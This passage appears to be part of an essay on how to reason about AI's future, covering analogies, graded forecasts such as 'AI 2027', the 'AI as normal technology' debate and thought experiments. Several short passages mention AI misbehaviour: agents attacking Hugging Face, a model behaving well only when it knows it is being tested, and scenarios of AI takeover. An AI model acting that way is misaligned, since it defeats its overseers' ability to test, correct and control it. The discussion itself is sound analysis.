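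The main reply is that people build and train AI. AI companies choose what their models learn, test them before release, and change them when they misbehave. Gorillas had no such control over humans. The models also learn from human writing and so start with many of our concepts, whereas aliens would have developed without human influence.

That difference would break the analogy if training reliably gave AIs the goals people intend. But developers train a modern model by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and it may learn something they didn't want. OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so building a system doesn't guarantee control over it, though its developers may still be able to prevent another attack. Researchers need experiments on AI to find out how well training works, since knowing more about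 gorillas won't help.

### Barnett's objection

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* defends the use of analogies but refers readers to the researcher Matthew Barnett's warning about how they can mislead. Barnett dislikes most analogies about AI risk. He accepts them as a way to explain an idea, but thinks people routinely mistake them for evidence and come away with a detailed picture of AI that nobody has justified.

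Barnett also thinks people choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, once compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He would use an analogy to estimate a probability only after looking for all the relevant cases, including those that point the other way. Otherwise, he wants people to argue directly about how AI systems work.

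One commenter answered that nobody has a good theory of how future AIs will think, so Barnett's alternative also rests on comparisons. Barnett expects people to shape AIs to fill human roles, and calls this a straightforward extrapolation from current systems. This extrapolation assumes that future systems will resemble present ones in the ways that matter. Another commenter recommended giving two competing analogies and explaining which fits better.

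The best answer to Barnett combines this advice with the test for analogies. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives this example: cigarettes do harm and governments regulate them, so governments should regulate AI if it might also do more harm than good. The argument works only if AI shares the features of cigarettes that justify regulation. Once someone names those features, other people can check whether AI has them, and the analogy becomes the kind of direct argument Barnett wants.

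We can do the same with his two animals. A chimpanzee can be dangerous despite a kind upbringing because upbringing changes only part of its nature. A golden retriever is usually safe because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and kept the friendly ones. Developers, like breeders, keep the versions of a model that behave well, which supports the comparison with the retriever. But a dog doesn't know that a breeder is judging it. If a model can tell when people are testing it, it may behave well only then, and selection will work less reliably. The comparison gives researchers a specific question to investigate: do models behave differently when they think nobody is testing them?

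Barnett is right about people who consider only the chimpanzee, but his objection has less force against someone who uses the chimpanzee to refute a general claim. If someone claims that any intelligent creature raised kindly will be safe, one dangerous chimpanzee raised that way disproves the claim, however many friendly dogs there are.

### Newman's rocket

Newman warns that analogies can mislead us into expecting the future to resemble the past, and that they help less the larger and newer a change is. He therefore rejects comparisons between AI and earlier labour-saving machines. He writes that a rocket that reaches 99 percent of orbital speed soon falls back to Earth, while a slightly more powerful one lets us explore the solar system. In his view, we can't use inventions that replaced some jobs to predict what happens when machines replace all of them.

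The rocket analogy is itself about a very large change, so Newman's warning seems to apply to it. The warning matters little if the rocket only illustrates that a small increase can sometimes make a large difference. Newman needs another argument to show that automation has such a threshold, and he offers one about robots that build robots. If they do half the steps, the cost falls by half, but if they do every step, the labour cost disappears.

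His own example doesn't fit the rocket analogy well. If all steps cost the same and robots do 99 percent of them for almost nothing, a new robot already costs about a hundredth as much as before, whereas a rocket at 99 percent of orbital speed has no comparable benefit. The threshold is more convincing for jobs. Demand for the last 1 percent of the work may grow and keep many people employed, as the railways kept horses busy, but only until machines can do that work too.

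Newman's warning is a bigger problem for the horse analogy, which he also uses. If past automation is a poor guide to machines that can do everything, so is the tractor's effect on horses. He can still use the analogy to show that new work doesn't always appear, but not to predict what will happen to people.

The warning also assumes that AI will bring an unusually large change, which many of the people Newman wants to persuade deny. Someone who expects AI to be about as important as the spreadsheet has no reason to stop comparing it to earlier software. To change that person's mind, Newman would have to show that machines are learning to do the work they still do badly, such as designing evaluations that METR's staff would want to use.

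## Scenarios and forecasts compared with what happened

If people tend to project the present onto the future, they will mostly have underestimated change in their past predictions about AI. Enough of those predictions can now be checked against what happened. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but they have often overestimated its effects on jobs, politics and public opinion.

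### Stories told backwards and forwards

In 2021 a user of the forum LessWrong asked what signs of AGI were already visible. People were to imagine looking back from ten years later, when AGI existed and everyone could see how close it had been. One person answered with a fictional history dated July 2031. In it, the largest neural networks grew from 117 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) in 2018 to 32 trillion in 2021, reached the scale of the human brain in 2022, and became the first real AGI in 2023. In another answer, a researcher trains a game-playing program on a single chip, and soon afterwards the US president announces the destruction of every supercomputer in China and Russia.

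The exercise can help someone who has never taken AGI seriously notice evidence for it. But people who already know an outcome can find signs of it almost anywhere. A fairer exercise would ask people to list the signs they would expect if AGI were near, then the signs they would expect if it were decades away. The useful signs would be those that appear on only one list, unlike fast-growing networks, which could easily appear on both.

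Kokotajlo started from the present instead. For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year. Several times he couldn't think of anything better, so he wrote down something that seemed implausible. He expected events to depart from the story quickly, and said that anyone who held this against him should produce an equally detailed story, written in 2021, that did better.

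### The 2026 that Kokotajlo expected

Clara Collier (2026) of the magazine *Asterisk* went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. She calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate", though several were wrong or off by years.

| Year in the story | What Kokotajlo wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers this within about a year | Roughly right. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023 |
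| 2023 | Self-driving cars are not coming soon | Too cautious. Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | The main US controls came in October 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse, and most of the factories were late |
| 2024 | Excitement about AI fades | It grew |
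| 2025 | Developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer | Right, and slightly early |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero did well in 2022, against people who did not know it was a machine |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right about assistants. Kokotajlo says chatbot users now number in the billions |
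| 2026 | Rival ideologies have their own parts of the internet, each with its own AI for censorship and propaganda | Did not happen |

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), another reader scored 35 of Kokotajlo's claims about 2022 to 2024, judging 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. The reader did the scoring in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and some of the claims, such as "the hype is building", were vague. Kokotajlo predicted technology better than its social effects, and if anything he underestimated AI's abilities.

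Kokotajlo's largest mistake was about propaganda. He told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and to moderate content accordingly. He assumed that they would keep doing this with better AI, and that conservatives would build their own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies sided with Donald Trump. Kokotajlo had imagined large changes in the technology but assumed that the politics of 2021 would last another five years. He still thinks AI propaganda could be as widespread as he feared, because the people behind it would hide it. That is possible, but without evidence, the prediction should count as wrong.

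He was also right about AI agents but wrong about how companies would make them. He thought they would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. This is reassuring about the method, because a forecast can be wrong about the mechanism and still be right about the result if there is more than one way to reach it.

Collier suggests that people who expect fast progress in AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagrees, pointing out that he was too optimistic about chip factories but never predicted that robots would be everywhere. His forecast for self-driving cars supports him, since he expected less progress than there was.

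The story stops in 2026, but Kokotajlo had drafted a sequel in which AI takes over in 2027. He later wrote that many readers who thought AGI was more than 20 years away had found the story reasonable, without noticing that the AI abilities in it were nearly enough for a takeover. His success so far is good evidence that he can predict the next few technical steps. It is weaker evidence for the takeover, which also depends on AIs' goals and whether people can stop them. The story also gets attention because it did well, while few people reread another story from the same year that had AGI arriving in 2023.

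### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI agents take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The timetable was somewhat faster than the authors' median forecasts at the time.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the other predictions were on pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, rose from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly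 more than the predicted $18 billion.

The 65 percent depends on how they averaged. When they gave each prediction equal weight, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent, but they rejected these figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. To their credit, they chose the less flattering number. They also report that the length of coding task AI can complete grew 1.04 times as fast as their model's central path but 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. They were more lenient in other judgments, such as marking a long passage about how companies train models as correct while admitting that it had already been true when they wrote it.

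*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that events in September 2025 were only about a month behind the scenario, though the review covered just the earliest and easiest predictions.

The authors' expectations have moved back and forth since then. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following The Guardian, reported that they now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) discussed what would shorten the forecasts, such as solid studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. By August, the forecasts had shortened slightly, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

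Then METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's share alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system an even chance of arriving before 2029.

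METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, progress would probably no longer be ahead of the scenario. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks those people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the AI companies were already reporting this kind of acceleration.

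### Forecasts of test scores that were too low

In August 2021 Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems, by the following June. The best score at the time was 6.9 percent. The forecasters' median prediction was 12.7 percent, and the actual result was 50.3 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in a larger tournament. In 2022 it asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, about AI and other subjects. In 2025 the institute checked what probabilities both groups had given to results AI had since achieved.

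| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Both groups expected too little progress in AI but too much in some other technologies. They predicted that hydrogen made with clean energy would be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and that machines would be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air. This suggests that their mistake about the medal came from something specific to AI.

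A single wrong input can make a long-range forecast inaccurate, as happened with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of when training a transformative AI would become affordable. According to a retrospective quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, training becomes 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. She had taken her rate from an older image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements.

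More recent forecasts of test scores have been more accurate. At the end of 2024, 421 people took part in a survey by the website AI Digest that asked them to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the results.

| | When the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
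| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

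Half of the respondents, who were not typical members of the public, expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, the group underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

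Experts are still raising their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, its panel came to expect AI to have a larger impact by 2040. If the panel's expectations keep rising with each survey, it could have predicted the revisions.

### Forecasts that expected too much

In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". He clearly expected the world to change. He had seen programs prove theorems in logic and assumed that the rest of human thought would soon follow.

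In 2016, Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. American regulators have since approved hundreds of AI products for radiology, but in 2025 the country's hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of radiologists had grown by 55 percent since 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

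By one count, radiologists spend about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The rest goes to work such as talking to patients and other doctors, and planning and supervising scans. If software interpreted the images instantly, each radiologist could, by Amdahl's law, do about 1.6 times as much work. A hospital could then employ fewer radiologists or carry out more scans. When scans became faster in the past, doctors ordered more of them.

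AI has also changed work more slowly than people recently predicted. In January 2025 Sam Altman thought agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Programming agents became popular, but agents that book trips or order food had trouble attracting users, as *AI 2027* had predicted. In March 2025 Amodei predicted AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That did not happen at most companies, though he has since said AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

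Some forecasters expected too much revenue. *How did Leopold do?* checks the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted annualized AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the best figure his assessor found in the spring was $60 billion. His prediction was too high by a factor of 1.7, a smaller error than that of the 421 forecasters, who were too low by a factor of 1.9 for 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

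Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", meaning something like Amodei's country of geniuses, by early 2027, so a major forecast will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction specific enough to check and argued that it would probably turn out to be wrong.

The form of a question also affects the kind of mistake people make. The *State of AI Report* (2026) counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the predictions it made between 2018 and 2024. It grades its own predictions and deliberately chooses unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. When a prediction of a striking event fails, it is usually because the event didn't happen, whereas an estimate of a score can be too high or too low. Lists of failed prophecies therefore make forecasters look more excitable than they are.

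### Why better scores may not change much

Researchers can track benchmark scores from month to month and extend the trend. They have much less data on how AI affects hospitals or elections, and those effects also depend on what other people do. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is an exception, because customers have paid for AI sooner than almost anyone expected, although a company may buy AI for every employee before it knows how they will use it.

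AI tests also tend to use work that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a forecast that was far too low for this reason. Its writer had expected AI to manage programming tasks about four times as long as METR's if they were easy and cheap to check, but it managed tasks around 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the manageable length was only a third to a half of METR's figure. So if METR's figure is 16 hours, the same model might manage 320 hours of easily checked programming but only five to eight hours of ordinary company work. Someone who has seen AI do only easily checked programming will expect offices to change sooner than they do.

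### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for continuity. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI over decades and stay in control of it. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

AI methods, the products people build with them, and the use of those products advance at different speeds. A new model can appear within months, but a company then has to turn it into something reliable, and its customers have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor in the 1890s gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

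AI use spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of the cases. That failure gives hospitals good reason to test the next product for longer, even if it does well on a medical exam. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about GPT-4's high score on the bar exam, since a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions.

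They also think that counts of users make AI seem more widespread than it is. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but their use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. People can be slow to adopt a better product even when it is one click away. Altman said in August 2025 that before GPT-5 came out, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users used its reasoning models on a given day.

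This argument passes the test for assumptions of continuity better than most because it includes the causes of delay. Some of these causes would weaken as machines improved. A more reliable model would need less checking, and one that could learn a hospital's routines by itself would save staff much of the work of reorganising. Licensing laws and patients' wish to see a doctor would not disappear so easily. The argument also explains the mistake about radiologists, but it did not lead people to expect AI companies' revenue to grow nearly fivefold in 2025.

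### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project answered in July 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that AI is already spreading quickly, including among doctors, lawyers and government officials, because individuals don't wait for their institutions to adopt it. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient long before the hospital buys a medical AI. This is a fair objection to the claim that regulation keeps AI out of medicine. But a doctor who asks for a second opinion still sees the same number of patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly interested in when the work itself changes. The reply also shows how quickly ChatGPT gained users compared with other recent products. Most of those users already had a phone and an internet connection, whereas factories in 1890 had to wait for power lines.

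Another disagreement is about how quickly AI can learn to do risky work. Narayanan and Kapoor think it has to gain experience slowly, as self-driving cars did over millions of miles. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, so driving doesn't inherently require millions of miles of practice, and better methods could remove the delay. One reader objected that the teenager has already spent sixteen years moving about in the world and may have inherited much of the skill. That weakens the comparison, though a future AI might also draw on what it had learned from many other tasks.

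The two sides also measure research differently. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but that researchers may be crowding around the same few ideas. The AI Futures Project looks instead at results, writing that AI's use of computing power becomes about twice as efficient every year, so researchers don't seem to be stuck even though they still use the same basic design.

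The most important disagreement is about AI that improves AI. The AI Futures Project expects this process to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that today's limits no longer matter. If so, slow adoption in hospitals would not delay the process, because only AI companies would need to use the technology. The forecast depends on whether research at those companies can speed up without waiting for chips and experiments.

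### Observations that would favour each side

Much of what happens in the next year or two will fit both views. In a joint article from November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until something like strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal. Slow adoption of AI by law firms over a year is therefore no evidence against an intelligence explosion in 2027.

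AI companies are a better place to look. They can use a new model on the day they finish it, their staff know how to work with it, and a computer can check much of its work. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that AI research should speed up before most other work, so METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't refute it. A speed-up that kept growing from one model to the next would count more strongly against their view. If programmers became faster every few months while overall progress stayed at the same pace, that would support it, because something other than programming would be limiting progress.

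Outside those companies, the delay between AI being able to do a task and being used for it is worth measuring. Suppose a model can handle routine insurance claims as well as a trained clerk in 2027. If most insurers still have clerks check every claim in 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about insurance. If insurers stop checking within a year, and the delay is even shorter for the next kind of work, the AI Futures Project has the better case. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Forecasting tournaments can test this prediction before any institution changes.

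Paired predictions would show whether each side expects too much or too little of AI. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) pairs an easier task with a harder one in each of five areas (game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics), and gives AI about an 80 percent chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of doing the harder one. Over many such pairs, a forecaster who expects too little will see AI do more than a fifth of the harder tasks, and one who expects too much will see it fail at more than a fifth of the easier ones. A pair about whether large hospitals let software report routine X-rays without a radiologist would test the normal-technology view more directly.

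## What a thought experiment can and cannot establish

Karnofsky never claimed that anyone would build the Duplicator, so we can't check his thought experiment against events the way we can check a forecast once its date has passed. To judge an exercise like his, we need to know how imagining something can teach us about the world.

### Thought experiments as arguments

Galileo imagined tying a light musket ball to a heavy cannonball and dropping them together. Followers of Aristotle believed that heavier things fall faster. If so, the musket ball should hold the cannonball back, and the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. But the pair is also heavier than the cannonball, so it should fall faster. It can't do both, and Galileo concluded that everything falls at the same speed, leaving aside air resistance. He seems to have learned something about nature without doing an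 experiment.

Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, replies that Galileo gave an ordinary argument in the form of a story. He thinks pure thought can only rearrange what people already know, so a thought experiment is no stronger than its premises. Some premises may be everyday knowledge that nobody states. The imagined scene makes the argument easier to accept but adds no evidence, since Galileo's argument would work just as well with a brick and a pebble.

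Norton points out that people can usually find a thought experiment for either side of a question. In one, a helicopter rotor repeatedly doubles in diameter and turns half as fast each time. Each doubling quadruples the rotor's area and halves the speed of the air, so twice as much air passes through each second and the lift stays the same. After infinitely many doublings, an infinitely large rotor that isn't turning should still hold the helicopter up. In the opposing thought experiment, the rotor isn't turning to begin with, so it produces no lift however often it doubles in size. Both are easy to follow, so we can choose between them only by finding the bad step. Norton finds it in the jump to infinity, where the air no longer moves.

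He also imagines an electric motor that turns a generator, which powers the motor, with a meter showing electricity left over. The machine is impossible because it would create energy from nothing, but it is as easy to picture as Galileo's falling balls.

### Newman's chief executive, premise by premise

If Norton is right, we can test a story by writing it out as an argument. Newman's chief executive learns of a rival's new product at 2:00 in the morning, and her customers' AI representatives call a minute later. The scene suggests that companies will have hours, not months, to respond to a competitor. Newman doesn't list his premises, but his argument might go like this:

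1. Software can do the work of a company's designers, engineers and sales staff at any hour.
2. Customers let AI representatives decide what to buy.
3. The representatives act as soon as they learn of a better product.
4. Nothing else makes customers wait before they switch.
5. So a company can lose its customers within hours of a rival's launch.

Premise 1 is part of the definition of "human-level machines", and premise 3 is easy to accept once software does the buying. Premise 2 is a prediction about what people will delegate. A hospital might let software order its gloves but not choose its heart valves. Premise 4 is easy to miss, and it is false for many products today. Phone customers sign two-year contracts, and an airline can't switch to a new aircraft until a factory has built it and a regulator has approved it.

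One can easily write a rival story in which premise 4 is false. The representatives call at 2:01 and learn at 2:02 that their contracts run until March, so the chief executive can do nothing more that night. Finding out which story is more realistic requires looking at the contracts, factories and regulators in a particular industry, because imagining the stories in more detail can't settle the question.

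The four premises don't mention the chief executive because the conclusion doesn't depend on her. But a reader who concludes that running a company will be exhausting has added the premise that people will still run companies. If software can do her job too, she didn't need to be awake at night. Newman wants to show how different the future will be, but his scene still seems to include a human boss.

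### What imagining adds

The philosopher Tamar Gendler thinks Norton leaves something out. In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), she argues that Galileo's story can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information could not. A stubborn Aristotelian could escape the contradiction by saying that the tied balls count as one object when the string is tight and as two when it is loose. This is logically consistent, but anyone who pictures the balls falling can tell that a slightly tighter string wouldn't suddenly change their speed. Gendler thinks people know a lot that they have never put into words and can use only by imagining a particular case. In *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004), she accepts that mental images can mislead, but argues that they are sometimes reliable enough to justify a belief.

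In *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes an experiment that supports Gendler. Schwartz and Black asked people to picture a narrow cup and a wide cup of the same height, filled with water to the same level, and to say whether one would need to be tilted further before it poured. Only 18.8 percent correctly chose the narrow cup. But when people closed their eyes and tilted real cups until the imaginary water would pour, all of them tilted the narrow cup further.

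Lombrozo concludes that people can always rewrite a thought experiment as an argument afterwards, but often could not have reached the conclusion through the argument. She suggests more tentatively that thinking something through can improve people's later beliefs even if the immediate result is wrong. In one study, eighth-graders who explained a text about blood circulation to themselves learned more than students who read it twice, although many of their explanations were mistaken. Explaining seems to have helped them notice where their ideas conflicted with the text.

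Norton can accept the result with the cups, since he allows unstated knowledge as a premise, but he would insist that the knowledge comes from somewhere. People know how cups pour because they have poured thousands of drinks, but nobody has lived among human-level machines. Stuart (2020), in *Thought Experiments*, mentions a similar criticism, that thought experiments rely on mental abilities that evolved for everyday situations. How much we can learn by imagining AGI therefore depends on which part we imagine. Most people have made decisions in a hurry, so someone who pictures having 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev may learn something about how she would behave. But she has no comparable experience of an economy that doubles every month.

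The students also had a correct text in front of them. Someone who writes a history of the next five years can't check it until those years have passed, so she will learn most from it if she keeps it and compares it with events, as Kokotajlo did. Explaining can also make learning worse, as Lombrozo and her colleagues found when the examples followed no general pattern, presumably because people looked for one anyway. Someone who explains how AI came to transform the world may likewise find a single cause for what will really be a string of accidents.

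Imagining a case can also reveal beliefs that contradict each other. The office manager may believe that companies replace staff whenever a machine does the work more cheaply, and also that her forty colleagues will keep their jobs. She may not notice the conflict until she tries to imagine next year's budget, and even then she may not change her mind. In *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, Bascandziev found that the 575 people in an experiment gave inconsistent answers but did not revise them unprompted. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, describes a more encouraging study, in which people were less likely to repeat a common mistake about force and motion after thought experiments had drawn out their conflicting intuitions.

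### Wilkes on what else would be different

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes distrusted thought experiments such as the one in which people split in two like amoebas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), she complained that they often leave out the background. If people regularly split, would both halves own the original person's house, and would both go to prison for a crime committed before the split? Wilkes thought that if we can't say what else would be different, we don't know what we are imagining, and our verdict on it is worthless.

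The office manager's better chatbot has this problem, and so do more careful pictures. In Newman's world, for example, it isn't clear who can afford the rival's product if software has taken everyone's job.

Wilkes also thought that human abilities depend on one another in ways that stories leave out, and she rejected any thought experiment in which a computer is a person. That would rule out Karnofsky's digital people, which seems too strict. But she had reason to worry about such stories. In 1988, when her book came out, anyone who imagined a machine that wrote good essays would probably have given it the other abilities of a good essayist, such as getting better at the job over several months with the same editor. Today's language models can write the essays but don't normally improve in this way.

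The best reply to Wilkes is that a thought experiment needs detail only where the detail affects the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking whether stars would have formed if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Physicists can learn from this question without saying what else would be different. Similarly, Restrepo concludes that wages would approach the cost of the computing power that can replace a worker. This conclusion depends on assumptions about machines and markets, but not on whether people still marry.

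If we don't know a relevant detail, we can imagine the case both ways. If Newman's company loses its customers overnight whether or not most people have jobs, we don't need to settle whether they do. If the answer depends on whether they do, we know we need to investigate that. This works well for narrow questions but not for "what would daily life be like?", because almost everything affects the answer. Wilkes seems to be right about questions that broad.

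### Nordmann on the slide from "if" to "now"

In a 2007 paper about nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised people who write about future technology for beginning with an "if", such as "if we could connect brains to computers", and soon discussing what society has to do about it today. Readers who agreed only that something might be possible end up treating it as if it were coming. Nordmann thought that this wasted ethical concern, which is scarce, on imaginary problems.

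Someone could easily do the same with AGI by arguing that if machines could do every job, nobody could live on wages, so parliament must introduce a basic income this year. This argument is missing at least two premises, one about how likely such machines are and one about why the law can't wait.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to this kind of criticism in 2008, arguing that ethicists should work on whatever allows them to protect what is most valuable, even if it isn't a current or likely problem. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on a plan that will save $20 billion if machines take over most jobs by 2039. If the chance of this is 20 percent, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies for AGI by then, the plan saves $4 billion on average and is worth its cost. At 1 percent, it saves only $200 million on average, which is less than it costs. Even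 at 20 percent, the government should probably wait if the plan would work equally well starting in 2034, because it will know more by then.

Roache's reply answers Nordmann only if someone has estimated the scenario's probability and has a reason to act early. Without a serious estimate, large stakes can justify almost anything, since on paper even a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000 trillion is worth spending $1 billion to prevent. Nordmann's criticism is therefore fair when someone goes straight from imagining a scenario to recommending a policy, but it gives us no reason to stop asking what we would do if machines could do every job.

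### When imagining makes an event seem likelier

Imagining an event can make people think it is more likely, even if they learn nothing new about it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll published the result in 1978, along with a similar experiment about a college football team's coming season.

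In 1991 Derek Koehler reviewed many studies of this kind and concluded that people become more confident in a claim after any task that makes them temporarily treat it as true. They begin to see the question in terms of that claim, and they look for and interpret evidence accordingly. Asking them to explain how the opposite could happen reduces the effect.

Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem *less* likely, if the event is hard to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. In the same way, a robot uprising might seem more likely than a less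 familiar disaster simply because films have made it easier to imagine.

Detail can mislead people too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second forecast can't be more likely than the first, because whenever it comes true, the first does too. In general,

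P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and since the last term is at most 1, adding B can never raise the probability. Yet the typical estimate was 0.14 percent for the plain forecast and 0.47 percent for the detailed one. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

A scenario that gives dates for events can lead readers to make the same mistake. Each step can make the next seem more natural, but every uncertain step makes the whole story less likely. The broader claim could still be quite likely, because it may come true in other ways.

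However, it isn't obvious which group of analysts made the larger mistake. Each group saw only one question, so the analysts given the plain forecast may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If so, the detail was useful because it suggested a way for relations to break down. Similarly, a scenario can reasonably raise someone's estimate of the chance of AGI by showing her a route she had overlooked. But her estimate for AGI by *any* route must then be at least as high as her estimate for that scenario.

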